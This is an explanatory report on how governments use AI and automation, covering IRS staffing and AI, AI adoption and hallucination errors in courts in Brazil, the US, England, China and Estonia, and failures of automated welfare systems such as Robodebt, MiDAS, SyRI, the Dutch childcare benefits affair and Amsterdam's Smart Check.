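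Then the agency lost much of its staff. Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks* reports that 31,273 employees, about 30% of the workforce, left or accepted an offer to leave between January 2025 and January 2026. They included a third of the revenue agents, who carry out audits. FedScoop reports that IT lost 42% of its staff, though about a third of those had moved to other work inside the agency.

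The cuts directly affected the IRS's AI work. The main research unit lost 63 people who had worked on AI, and the team that oversees AI lost more than three quarters of its staff. Another team, under the chief technology officer, paused or suspended its support for 10 of its 11 AI projects. The IRS had no plan to replace the lost skills.

These losses suggest that AI cannot simply replace tax officials, because an audit model makes each auditor more productive but cannot collect tax on its own. One official told GAO that the agency might not deploy a model for ranking returns because it may no longer have the staff to do the audits. Others warned that, over time, fewer audits will produce fewer known outcomes, and the agency may then be unable to retrain its models when tax law changes.

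Early revenue figures fit this account. Audits collected $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (Horsley, 2026) also links the drop in enforcement collections to the staff cuts. The loss of auditors is the most likely cause, though audit revenue can also depend on the timing of a few very large cases.

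The agency has kept adding AI in areas that do not depend on auditors. Its voice bots and chatbots handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, up from over 5 million the year before. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) reported that the agency began rolling out its first AI agents in November 2025, using Salesforce's Agentforce, in the Office of Chief Counsel, the Taxpayer Advocate Service and the Office of Appeals.

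By October 2026 the IRS chief was promoting an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). The IRS had hired more than 4,000 people that year, but its headcount had hardly changed. The inspector general considers that headcount consistent with historical levels, but also found that the cuts happened quickly and removed many experienced employees (Heckman 2026, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*).

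## How much do courts use AI, and for what?

Courts rarely get feedback as clear as the result of a tax audit, so they have less to train a predictive model on. But they handle enormous amounts of text, and language models are good at searching, summarising and drafting it. This section therefore considers separately how many courts use AI to help with that work and whether any let software decide cases.

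### Brazil's count of projects

Brazil has the best records of AI use in courts. Its National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts, has surveyed them about AI since 2020. CNJ's *Pesquisa Inteligência Artificial no Judiciário 2024* (2025) covers 92 of the country's 95 courts and judicial councils. In the table, the number of older projects is the total minus the new ones.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
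|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and councils that answered | 88 | 94 | 92 |
| New projects | 85 | about 110 | 98 |
| Older projects | 26 | about 30 | 80 |
| All existing projects | 111 | 140 | 178 |

The total number of projects grew by 38 in 2024 even though courts started fewer projects than the year before. All of the growth came from older projects, and much of it probably reflects a change in the questionnaire. In 2024 the CNJ redesigned the form to separate new projects from older ones that were still active, which earlier surveys had not clearly distinguished. The 2023 figure for older projects is hard to believe, because it implies that only about 30 of the 111 projects from 2022 still existed a year later.

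The number of new projects is a better measure of speed. In Brazilian courts it rose in 2023 and fell by 11% in 2024, although the CNJ estimated the 2023 number by comparing old survey answers. Courts that started no projects in 2024 mostly blamed a lack of specialists or said other technology projects came first. Chatbots replaced some in-house projects, but only 11% of answers to a question about this reported a reduction.

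Of the 178 existing projects, 102 were in routine use: 60 older ones and 42 of the new ones.

### What happened to the older projects

Unusually, the 2024 survey followed up earlier projects one by one, which is difficult to do with the US federal inventories. Of the 92 projects on which courts gave an update, 60 were in production and 12 (13%) had been discontinued. By comparison, agencies marked roughly 9% of US federal entries as retired in 2025.

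Of the 92 projects, 45 were already in production in 2023, and all 45 were still running a year later. The other 47 had apparently not reached production. Of those, 15 went into production during the year, 12 stopped, and 20 were still in development or waiting to be switched on.

This is weak evidence that courts keep using AI systems once they deploy them. If 6% of deployed systems closed each year, a group of 45 would still have no closures about one time in 16. The follow-up also missed at least 48 of the 140 projects listed in 2023, and a court that has quietly dropped a system has little reason to report it.

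### One mapping, two reports

In November 2025 the CNJ surveyed courts again and produced two reports from the answers, one counting courts and the other counting projects. CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) counts 43 courts with at least one project and 33 with AI in production, out of 51 that answered. CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* lists 157 projects in those 43 courts: 92 in production, 38 in testing, 23 in development, three at the idea stage and one discontinued. Both sets of figures can be right because one court can have several projects at different stages.

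Both the project report and the court report describe the 157 projects incorrectly. The project report's summary says all 157 started in 2024 or 2025, but its table by year shows only 128 starting then. The court report describes all 157 as in operation, though some are only tests or ideas.

The number of AI projects counted in Brazil's courts fell from 178 in 2024 to 157 in 2025. The 2024 survey went to all 95 bodies, but the 2025 exercise covered only the 57 state, labour and federal courts, six of which did not answer. The fall therefore does not show that the courts are retreating from AI.

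The count of one discontinued project may be too low, although the CNJ takes it as a sign that projects are sustainable. That project was a proof of concept at the Rio de Janeiro state court, which moved its function into another of its tools, ASSIS. Only 29 of the 157 projects started before 2024, whereas a year earlier courts had reported 60 such projects in production alone. Unless at least 31 of those belonged to bodies that the later exercise missed, some have closed, gone unreported or been listed again under a new start date. Relisting is quite possible, because in 37% of the 2024 answers, courts said they had redesigned projects around generative AI. Courts also fill in the list from scratch each time, which makes closures hard to find.

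### What Brazilian courts use it for

More than half of the projects in the 2025 mapping involve generative AI. Courts could list more than one task per project, and the most common were summarising documents (69 projects), classifying documents or cases (59) and generating text such as draft orders and rulings (56). Forty-five projects are chatbots, and 19 sort and distribute incoming cases. Judges and court staff are the main users, and only 25 projects are meant for the public.

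None of these tasks amounts to deciding a case, though drafting a ruling comes close. The CNJ classifies 52 projects as direct support for judging. Courts rated only six of the 157 projects as high risk and had not yet assessed 40. It is mostly unknown whether the tools help. Thirty-two projects have regular performance tracking, while 48 have no formal indicators.

In courts too, staff adopted AI faster than their institutions did. About 46% of the answers in the 2024 survey indicated use of generative AI. Among users, 58% of the answers on licences described people working through personal email accounts, often with a paid subscription they had bought themselves, and only 24% described licences the court had bought. By November 2025, 55% of courts had institutional licences and 24% relied on personal accounts. The questions and the sets of courts differ, so the size of the change is uncertain,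 but a shift from personal to institutional licences within about a year is plausible.

Courts' record-keeping has not kept pace with their use of AI. Sixteen of the 51 courts automatically log when someone uses generative AI in a ruling, and 18 said the question did not apply to them, so about half of the courts that use it this way keep a log. Courts' average rating of Sinapses, the national platform where they are supposed to store and audit their models, fell from 8.1 out of 10 in 2022 to 6.0 in 2024. They had not connected 81% of 2024's new projects to it.

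### American judges and the 61.6%

Project counts cover what institutions build, but judges also use AI tools themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed this use by emailing a short questionnaire in December 2025 to 502 judges, randomly selected from 1,738 US federal judges. Of the 112 who answered, 61.6% had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily.

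The random draw makes the 502 judges representative of the federal bench, but not the 112 who chose to reply. The paper's margin of error of nine percentage points covers only random sampling error and assumes that judges who did not reply are like those who did. Judges enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply, or those who use it may have preferred not to disclose it. The paper mentions both possibilities but cannot determine which was stronger.

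Of the 502 judges surveyed, 112 responded, and 69 of those had used AI. The share of the whole sample that had used AI could therefore be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 390 nonrespondents had, to 91%, if all of them had. For a majority of the sample to have used AI, about 47% of the nonrespondents must have done so. That is lower than the 62% rate among respondents, but the survey cannot rule out an even lower rate among nonrespondents. If they used AI at half the respondents' rate, the share for the whole sample would be about 38%.

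The finding on frequent use is much more reliable. For most federal judges to be weekly users, around 58% of those who did not reply would have to use AI at least weekly, compared with 22% of those who did. A gap that large would be very odd, so most federal judges were almost certainly not using AI weekly in late 2025. However, the survey is a year old, and without an earlier round it can't show how fast use is growing.

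Even among those who replied, the 61.6% figure is uncertain. On a later question, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including 15 people who had just reported using one of the tools. Most of these 15 used AI rarely or monthly, and may not have thought it worth counting.

The pattern of uses resembles Brazil's, with more search and less drafting. Thirty percent of the judges used AI for legal research and 15.5% to review documents. Two of 110 had used it to draft documents filed in a case, such as orders and opinions. Five said it informed their decisions. Two ticked "make decisions", few enough that they may have ticked it by mistake.

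The AI research feature in Westlaw, a legal database that courts have used for decades, was the tool the most judges had tried (38%), followed by ChatGPT (29%). Some of this adoption therefore required no decision by a court, because the supplier added AI to a product that courts already used.

The federal courts have no common practice either. A third of judges allow AI in their chambers, a fifth forbid it, and the rest discourage it, have no policy or have no staff. Judges reported more AI use by their staff than by themselves (40% against 30% for legal research), and several admitted they did not know what their law clerks, the junior lawyers who help them research and write, were using.

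### Errors in rulings, and the rules that followed

One judge in the survey described a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases it cited did not exist. Another judge had heard from a colleague about an AI-written transcript summary that included a witness who had never testified.

Errors like these have reached the public record. In July 2025 two federal judges took back rulings that contained invented or misattributed material. Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities lawsuit after lawyers pointed out quotations that did not appear in the cases cited. Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, released that October, Neals traced the errors to an intern who had used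 ChatGPT, and Wingate to a clerk who had used Perplexity. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

In both cases the judge was formally in charge and the procedure included human review, but people skipped it. Such errors come to light only when a party's lawyer looks up the citations, so two known cases are weak evidence of how many rulings contain them. A wrong summary of the facts would be harder to spot than a nonexistent case.

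At the end of July 2025, the office that administers the federal courts responded with interim guidance that allows AI, warns judges against delegating core judicial functions to it and asks courts to write their own policies. The two judges tightened review in their own chambers. Another judge told Jaitley and colleagues that, because of judges' mistakes with AI, they were not exploring it further for now, and one said that anyone caught using it in chambers would probably lose their job. Their survey went out weeks after the letters became public, which may have made some judges reluctant to admit using AI.

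In an earlier case in Brazil, the CNJ began investigating a federal judge in late 2023 over a ruling that cited precedents ChatGPT had made up. The CNJ's Resolution 615 of March 2025 set up a national AI committee for the courts. Courts now classify their AI systems by risk under the resolution. The number of AI projects kept growing in Brazil too.

The senior judiciary of England and Wales issued guidance on AI for judges in December 2023 and has revised it since. It lists summarising text and administrative writing as potentially useful applications, but recommends against using AI for legal research or legal analysis, and it makes judges personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name. American judges use AI most for legal research, although many of them do so with tools built on legal databases, while the warning in England and Wales is aimed mainly at public chatbots.

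English judges also have an approved tool, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, on their official devices. In a 2025 tax case, *VP Evans v HMRC*, the tribunal judge Christopher McNall said he had used it to summarise the documents, had checked the summaries and had made the decision himself. Judges don't have to disclose such use, so counting disclosures would be a poor way to estimate how many judges use AI.

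### China's assistant for loan cases

China is a common example of courts using AI to decide cases. *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* (Härmand, 2023) describes Xiaozhi, a system that courts there use in disputes over consumer credit and private loans. It schedules and transcribes hearings and analyses the evidence. By 2019 it could also assemble a chain of evidence, ask about missing facts and formulate the judgment.

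Officially, Xiaozhi is an assistant that the judge operates. Härmand, an Estonian judge, doubts that calling it an assistant means much, because in the accounts she read the judge seemed to have little room to change the questions the software asks. She found no description of its training data. Those accounts are secondary, some of them from the local press. They don't report how often judges depart from the software's draft, which would be better evidence of who decides than any official description.

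In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI in the courts under which the software's results serve only as a reference, the judge makes the ruling and is responsible for it, and users may stop using a tool at any time. This formal rule is very close to the English position. But China's top court was also promoting AI across the court system at the time, and a judge with a heavy caseload has good reasons to accept a finished draft from the software.

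### Estonia's robot judge

In March 2019 Wired reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge", and other outlets repeated the story. According to Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*, the justice ministry had asked Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, to build a system that would rule on claims of less than €7,000. Litigants could appeal its rulings to a human judge.

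Estonia's Ministry of Justice took almost three years to publish a denial of an article's claim that the country was developing an AI judge. *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the article misleading and says there had never been such a project "or even an ambition" for one. The ministry was then working on two tools that used machine learning, one to transcribe hearings and one to remove personal details from published rulings.

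Estonian courts now use a transcription tool, Salme, and an anonymiser, Krat, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026). Salme is about 92% accurate, and clerks correct its text. Early versions of Krat misidentified names and addresses, so staff had to check its work too. The courts were also testing an assistant that summarises single documents in the digital case file. None of these tools decides cases, but a presentation by a ministry adviser, Lauri, in *Towards fully digital courts with AI*, lists initial drafts of judgments as a next step.

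Estonia does have a procedure in which software issues binding orders, which Härmand dates to 2006, before the magazine story. A creditor files a claim of up to €8,000 online, and the system generates a payment order from the information supplied, without anyone examining whether the debt is justified. The debtor has 15 days to object, or 30 if abroad, and an objection moves the case to an ordinary court. If the debtor does not object, the creditor can enforce the order like a judgment. Court staff check matters such as jurisdiction and whether the papers reached the debtor. IDEAL, a project on cross-border enforcement, notes that a judge, an assistant judge or the information system may issue these orders.

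This is rule-based automation, and the software weighs no evidence. It can work without a judge because the law accepts the debtor's failure to respond as sufficient grounds. According to the ministry, the procedure handled around half of all civil cases in 2022, so the most consequential automation in Estonia's courts was a system that few people would call AI. The ministry's denial was accurate about machine learning, but the ministry also said in the same statement that it wanted to automate this procedure further.

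Judges then took a large part of it back. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that the courts had agreed to stop using the expedited procedure for consumer credit claims for now. In such cases the court must check whether the lender lent responsibly, and the procedure has no step for this check. Härmand, who heads the civil division of the country's largest district court, said the procedure was "just creating more debtors".

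The effect is visible in official statistics compiled by Luha, an analyst at the ministry. Courts decided 34,866 payment-order cases in 2025, 31.7% fewer than in 2024, and 58% fewer consumer credit claims than in 2023. Some of the work moved to ordinary courts, where new civil cases rose by 6.5%. Argo Virkebau, whose company owns a collection agency, told ERR News that the debtor's fees are about 20 times higher in a lawsuit than in a payment-order case. He has an interest in the faster route, but debtors who owe the money are worse off with the higher fee.

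The software worked as its designers intended, but tens of thousands of times a year the procedure left out a check the law requires. The reversal was only partial, since the system still processes other debts and child support claims. Estonia's Supreme Court has asked the EU's Court of Justice about orders issued without that check, according to EU Law Radar.

The ministry's response is more automation. Lauri's presentation includes an AI tool that checks consumer credit claims for responsible lending before they reach a judge. Judges closed the fast procedure to lenders so that this check could be made. If the tool works well enough for the courts to reopen the procedure, software will do the checking.

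## What happened when welfare agencies automated decisions?

Estonia's payment-order software left out a check that the law requires. Welfare agencies in Australia and Michigan made a similar mistake, but there the state was the creditor and could take the money directly from people's benefits or tax refunds.

### Robodebt

Australian law ties many benefits to what a person earns in each fortnight. Robodebt was a scheme for finding people who had been overpaid. It began as a pilot in early 2015, according to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, and ran under several names until late 2019. The software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in the review period and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported. If the figures differed, the person received a letter asking for an explanation. People who could not give enough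 information owed a debt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes this process, which lawyers call income averaging.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, reporting all this correctly. Dividing her annual income of A$26,000 by 26 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. For simplicity, suppose also that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

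| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight of work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due in each fortnight on benefits | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit paid over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Averaging gets her total income right but assigns some of it to the wrong months. These timing errors don't cancel out because she claimed nothing while she was working, so the software had no payments to revise upwards for those months. Someone with the same wage every fortnight would have got a correct result. But people on benefits often have irregular earnings, and students are especially exposed to these errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as an expert witness to the later public inquiry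 explained on Austaxpolicy.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some used their savings or went into debt to pay. In one test case, officials eventually asked a woman's employers for her real earnings, and her debt fell to A$1.48. Progress in Political Economy reports that, according to documents released later, the government had underpaid her by A$480.

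Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme started. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. A February 2015 briefing to ministers mentioned that legislation would be needed. By March the cabinet proposal said that no legislation would be needed, and it left out averaging. The government expected the measure to provide most of a A$1.7 billion saving over five years.

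Several bodies could have stopped Robodebt once it was running. An appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt, but each ruling settled only one person's case and the department carried on. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a chapter in a book edited by Zofia Bednarz and Monika Zalnieriute, reports that tribunals corrected 0.05% of robodebts. The national ombudsman investigated in 2017, but Australia's anti-corruption body found in 2026 that an official had misled the investigators.

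Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the inquiry's findings by APRA, Australia's banking regulator. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, as the test case reached court and lawyers filed a class action. That was more than four years after the launch and five years after the first legal warning.

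Courts were still dealing with the consequences of Australia's Robodebt scheme in 2026. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a A$112 million settlement on top of refunds. He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that between a blunder and a conspiracy, "one should usually choose a stuff up". A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, then made thousands of internal documents public. The victims' lawyers used them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

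On 23 June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach set aside the old settlement orders and approved a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Because the parties settled, no court has ruled on the claim that officials deliberately or recklessly broke the law. The new deal also covers close relatives who developed a psychiatric illness after a death that a robodebt materially contributed to.

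About 125,000 people registered for a share of the settlement, and Robodebt has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is well above the savings it was supposed to produce. Services Australia expects fixed payments to arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments for individually assessed claims to start in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

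Few people have faced consequences. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission announced that two of the six people the inquiry had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). One had misled another department while the cabinet proposal was being drafted, and the other had misled the ombudsman. The commission did not refer either for prosecution because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

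The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations. Two of them concern automation in general. They recommend that the government "consider" a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with the rules and algorithms open to independent experts, and a body with the power to audit such systems.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. For the next 22 months, the system could determine that a claimant had committed fraud, add penalties and interest, and begin collecting the money without any employee reviewing the case. In a federal lawsuit, workers alleged that it also spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks, the Robodebt mistake on a smaller scale, and treated failure to answer an online questionnaire as a sign of guilt.

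One of the accused was Grant Bauserman, who had collected benefits for about six months after leaving his job. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told him in December 2014 that he had concealed information and owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. It did not review what he had sent until that September, when it declared its earlier findings "null and void" and returned the money.

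Michigan's unemployment system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The state re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, a 93% error rate, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). That rate applies only to cases the computer decided alone, though headlines such as the one on Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) applied it to the state's fraud findings in general. Government Technology reported that employees had played some part in about 28,000 other cases.

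The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, of the fraud findings made with some human involvement, the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it reviewed that year. If the same rate held for all 28,000 such findings, about 34,000 of some 50,000 fraud findings, including the fully automated ones, were wrong. The error rate was roughly half that of the fully automated findings, which suggests that human involvement helped, but staff may have been handling different kinds of cases.

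Bad data made things worse because MiDAS reopened cases from as far back as 2007 using records converted from an older computer system. Appeal judges mentioned the data problem in many decisions. These appeals were the first large-scale sign that something was wrong. Citing a state audit, the local broadcaster FOX 17 (2016) reported that the appeals backlog peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

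The agency ended automatic fraud findings that August, well before the audit came out. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) reports that a settlement of the federal lawsuit made the change binding. So the worst of MiDAS lasted less than half as long as Robodebt, perhaps because people accused of fraud and billed five figures have a strong reason to appeal.

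Compensation was slower and reached far fewer people. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court held that workers had to file within six months of losing their money. The State of Michigan (2022) acknowledged that this cut the number who could be paid. In 2022 the same court ruled four to three that people could seek damages from the state for violating its constitution. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) put the number of affected workers at about 40,000. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

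MiDAS remained the agency's ordinary claims system for another 11 years. In 2023, the agency announced that a new platform would replace it (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing*, 2023). The platform, now called MiUI, went fully live on 9 November 2026 (Daily Press, *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI*, 2026) and completely replaced the old system (Briscoe, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, 2026). The state took 13 years to replace the software, although it had stopped the harmful function in less than two.

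### SyRI

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a Dutch government tool for finding people likely to be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. A public body linked files that agencies normally kept apart, such as those on work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits. It replaced names with codes and ran the linked data through a risk model. Only people with high scores were re-identified. Their names went to a government inspectorate and could then be passed to the agencies that had asked for the search.

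The tool searched the records of whole neighbourhoods instead of named suspects, and the government did not tell the people whose records were searched. Projects took place in Capelle aan den IJssel, Eindhoven, Haarlem and Rotterdam, mostly in poorer districts. In 2019 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that the projects had not uncovered any new fraud.

Privacy groups, a trade union and two well-known writers sued over the law that authorised SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system. On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court held that the law violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The plaintiffs did not have to show that SyRI had falsely accused anyone. The government had kept the model and its risk indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour. The court found that without this information neither a judge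 nor a resident could check whether the system was reliable or whether it discriminated by income or migration background. It accepted that the state may link data to fight fraud, but found the law's safeguards and transparency inadequate.

The Dutch government did not appeal the ruling against SyRI. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study of cancelled systems, dates SyRI from 2014 to 2020. The court challenge took less than two of those six years, from 2018 until the claimants won. Parliament has since passed a law that lets certain partnerships of agencies share data.

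### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The second Dutch case did far more damage. A division of the Dutch tax administration handles the allowance that working parents receive towards childcare. From 2013 it scored applications with a risk classification model that learned from earlier cases, and staff manually checked those with the highest scores. For part of that time, the score took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Staff were not told why an application had scored highly.

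A high score only led to a check, but the decisions officials made afterward ruined families. Officials read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove a small part of the required personal contribution lost the entire allowance. Someone who had received €9,000 and could not document €300 of her contribution could owe the full €9,000, and often several years' worth. Officials also treated many parents as deliberate fraudsters, which denied them payment plans. A separate anti-fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected their childcare agency.

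By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many had lost homes, jobs or relationships, and a large share had a migration background.

Parents and a few lawyers had protested for years. In August 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families at one agency and recommended compensation. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, continued to pursue the issue. The highest administrative court supported the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

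In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax administration's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the administration €2.75 million. The administration stopped using the model in 2020. A parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

Accounts differ on how much of the harm the software caused. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) treats the model as central and describes the use of nationality as racial profiling. The parliamentary committee spread the blame much more widely, among ministers, lawmakers, officials and judges. The committee's account explains more of the harm, because families selected for checks by a fair method would still have been left with debts they could not repay. But the model determined which families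 faced that risk, and it made discriminatory selection look like routine office work. Removing the model did little for people already in debt, and the compensation programme was still running in 2025.

### Smart Check

Amsterdam knew this history when it built Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. According to an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* (2025), the model scored applications on 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims, and sent those likely to contain errors to an investigator. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. The developers chose a type of model whose scores they could explain and left out nationality, gender and age. They also consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

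The team then tested for bias, mainly by comparing how often the model wrongly flagged applicants from different groups, since these rates can differ even when the overall rate is low. The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality more often. Nationality was not among the inputs, but other characteristics can stand in for it. The team then reweighted the training data, counting some past cases more heavily and others less so that the model would learn less from the skew in earlier investigations. This largely removed the difference on the historical data.

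In 2023 the city ran the corrected model for about three months on nearly 1,600 real applications. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did but was no better at finding those with errors. The responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project that November, after the city had spent roughly €500,000.

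The Smart Check pilot showed that a fix that works on old cases may not hold for new applicants. The city learned this because it measured accuracy and bias before deployment and had decided in advance to stop if the results were poor. It had also promised less than Australia did, so it had no budgeted savings to give up. Smart Check is often cited as proof that fair welfare algorithms are impossible, but one pilot of 1,600 cases can't show that, and some of the measured differences between groups may have been due to chance.

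The agency that runs Australia's disability insurance scheme wanted to replace caseworkers' evaluations with scores that would place each person in one of 400 template funding packages. Critics called the plan "robo-planning", and the government shelved it in July 2021, according to *The Automated Welfare State*. An earlier chatbot for the same scheme, Nadia, never got past its pilot because of the harm a single wrong answer could do.

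### Scoring job seekers in Austria

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, wanted to predict which unemployed people would find work and to spend its training budget accordingly. A research firm built the model using logistic regression, which adds up a number for each characteristic and converts the total into a probability. The top group had at least a 66% chance of finding three months' work within the next seven months. The bottom group had less than a 25% chance of finding six months' work within two years. The AMS planned to concentrate expensive support on the people in between.

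The firm's 2018 documentation included one version of the formula. It started at 0.10 and subtracted 0.14 for being a woman, 0.70 for being 50 or older, and 0.67 for a health impairment. Caring duties subtracted another 0.15, but only for women. With everything else at the baseline, a man under 30 had a total of 0.10, which converts to a 52% chance, while a woman aged 50 or older had a total of −0.74, or 32%.

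Johannes Kopf, a head of the AMS, replied that the model only described existing discrimination in the labour market, and that women would benefit because many would land in the middle group. His statistical point is fair, so the model's effect on disadvantaged groups depends on how the agency uses the score. *The Automated Welfare State* argues that, in job-seeker profiling generally, belonging to a disadvantaged group is an advantage if the score leads to voluntary training, and a burden if it leads to compulsory programmes or less help. In Austria the lowest scores led to cheaper help. A model can also misjudge people even when an agency uses its scores to help them. The chapter cites a study of a similar Flemish tool that was 2.6 times as likely to wrongly class job seekers born abroad as high risk.

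The AMS tested the system and planned to introduce it in January 2021 for everyone registered as unemployed nationwide. In August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited it for lack of a legal basis. The AMS won its appeal that December, but three years later the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that decision and sent the case back. It held that a score can itself count as an automated decision under EU data protection law if counsellors largely follow it. The AMS had always said that its counsellors would have the final word, but under this ruling that assurance is not enough, and a lower court has to look at how they would use the score in practice. The nationwide launch did not happen.

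### The French family benefits score

France's family benefits fund, the CNAF, has scored its claimants since about 2010. Each month a model estimates the risk, from 0 to 1, that a household's payments contain an error, and inspectors use high scores to choose whom to investigate. The fund pays more than 13 million households, which include over 30 million people. Its scoring system is by far the largest in this section and one of the longest-running.

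In late 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained and published two older versions of the fund's scoring code. A low income, unemployment, living on the minimum income benefit or spending a large part of one's income on rent all raised the score. So did receiving the disability allowance while working. The fund responds that overpayments do occur in these households because their entitlements are complicated and their incomes change, and that the score only starts a check by a person. Both claims are probably true, but the people who depend most on the fund still get the most inspections, which can be intrusive and can lead to suspended payments. American tax audits have shown a similar pattern.

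France's Court of Auditors refused to certify the family branch's accounts for 2022, citing about €5.8 billion in uncorrected errors. Errors might have been higher without the model, so this does not show that the model fails.

In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to order an end to the scoring. The fund kept using it while the case was pending. Unlike Robodebt, the scoring does not rest on a single false calculation or automatically create debts, so a court has to weigh a statistical disadvantage against the state's interest in correct payments. The Dutch court avoided that question in 2020 by ruling on secrecy.

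### What Britain dropped and what it kept

In January 2025 *The Guardian* reported, from documents released under freedom-of-information law, that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions had dropped at least six AI prototypes. They included A-cubed, meant to help jobcentre staff advise people looking for work, and Aigent, meant to speed up claims for a disability benefit. Officials wrote of "frustrations and false starts" and of the difficulty of making tools reliable and well tested enough to use widely. Since none of the prototypes was in routine use, no claimants had to be repaid and no court was involved. The department ended them without a public announcement.

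The fraud models lasted longer. The department kept using the Universal Credit advances model even though it had found differences between groups. An earlier assessment, from February 2024, became public only because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, asked for it.

A second system selects housing benefit claims for local councils to review. In 2024 the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained its results. The department's pilot had suggested that 64% of flagged claims would be wrong. In the three years from 2020 the actual figure was between 34% and 37%, so about two-thirds of the people flagged, more than 200,000, had been claiming correctly. Councils spent much more time on correct claims than the pilot had led them to expect. As with tax audits, the share of flagged claims that are wrong can fall without any change in the model if fewer claims overall are wrong.

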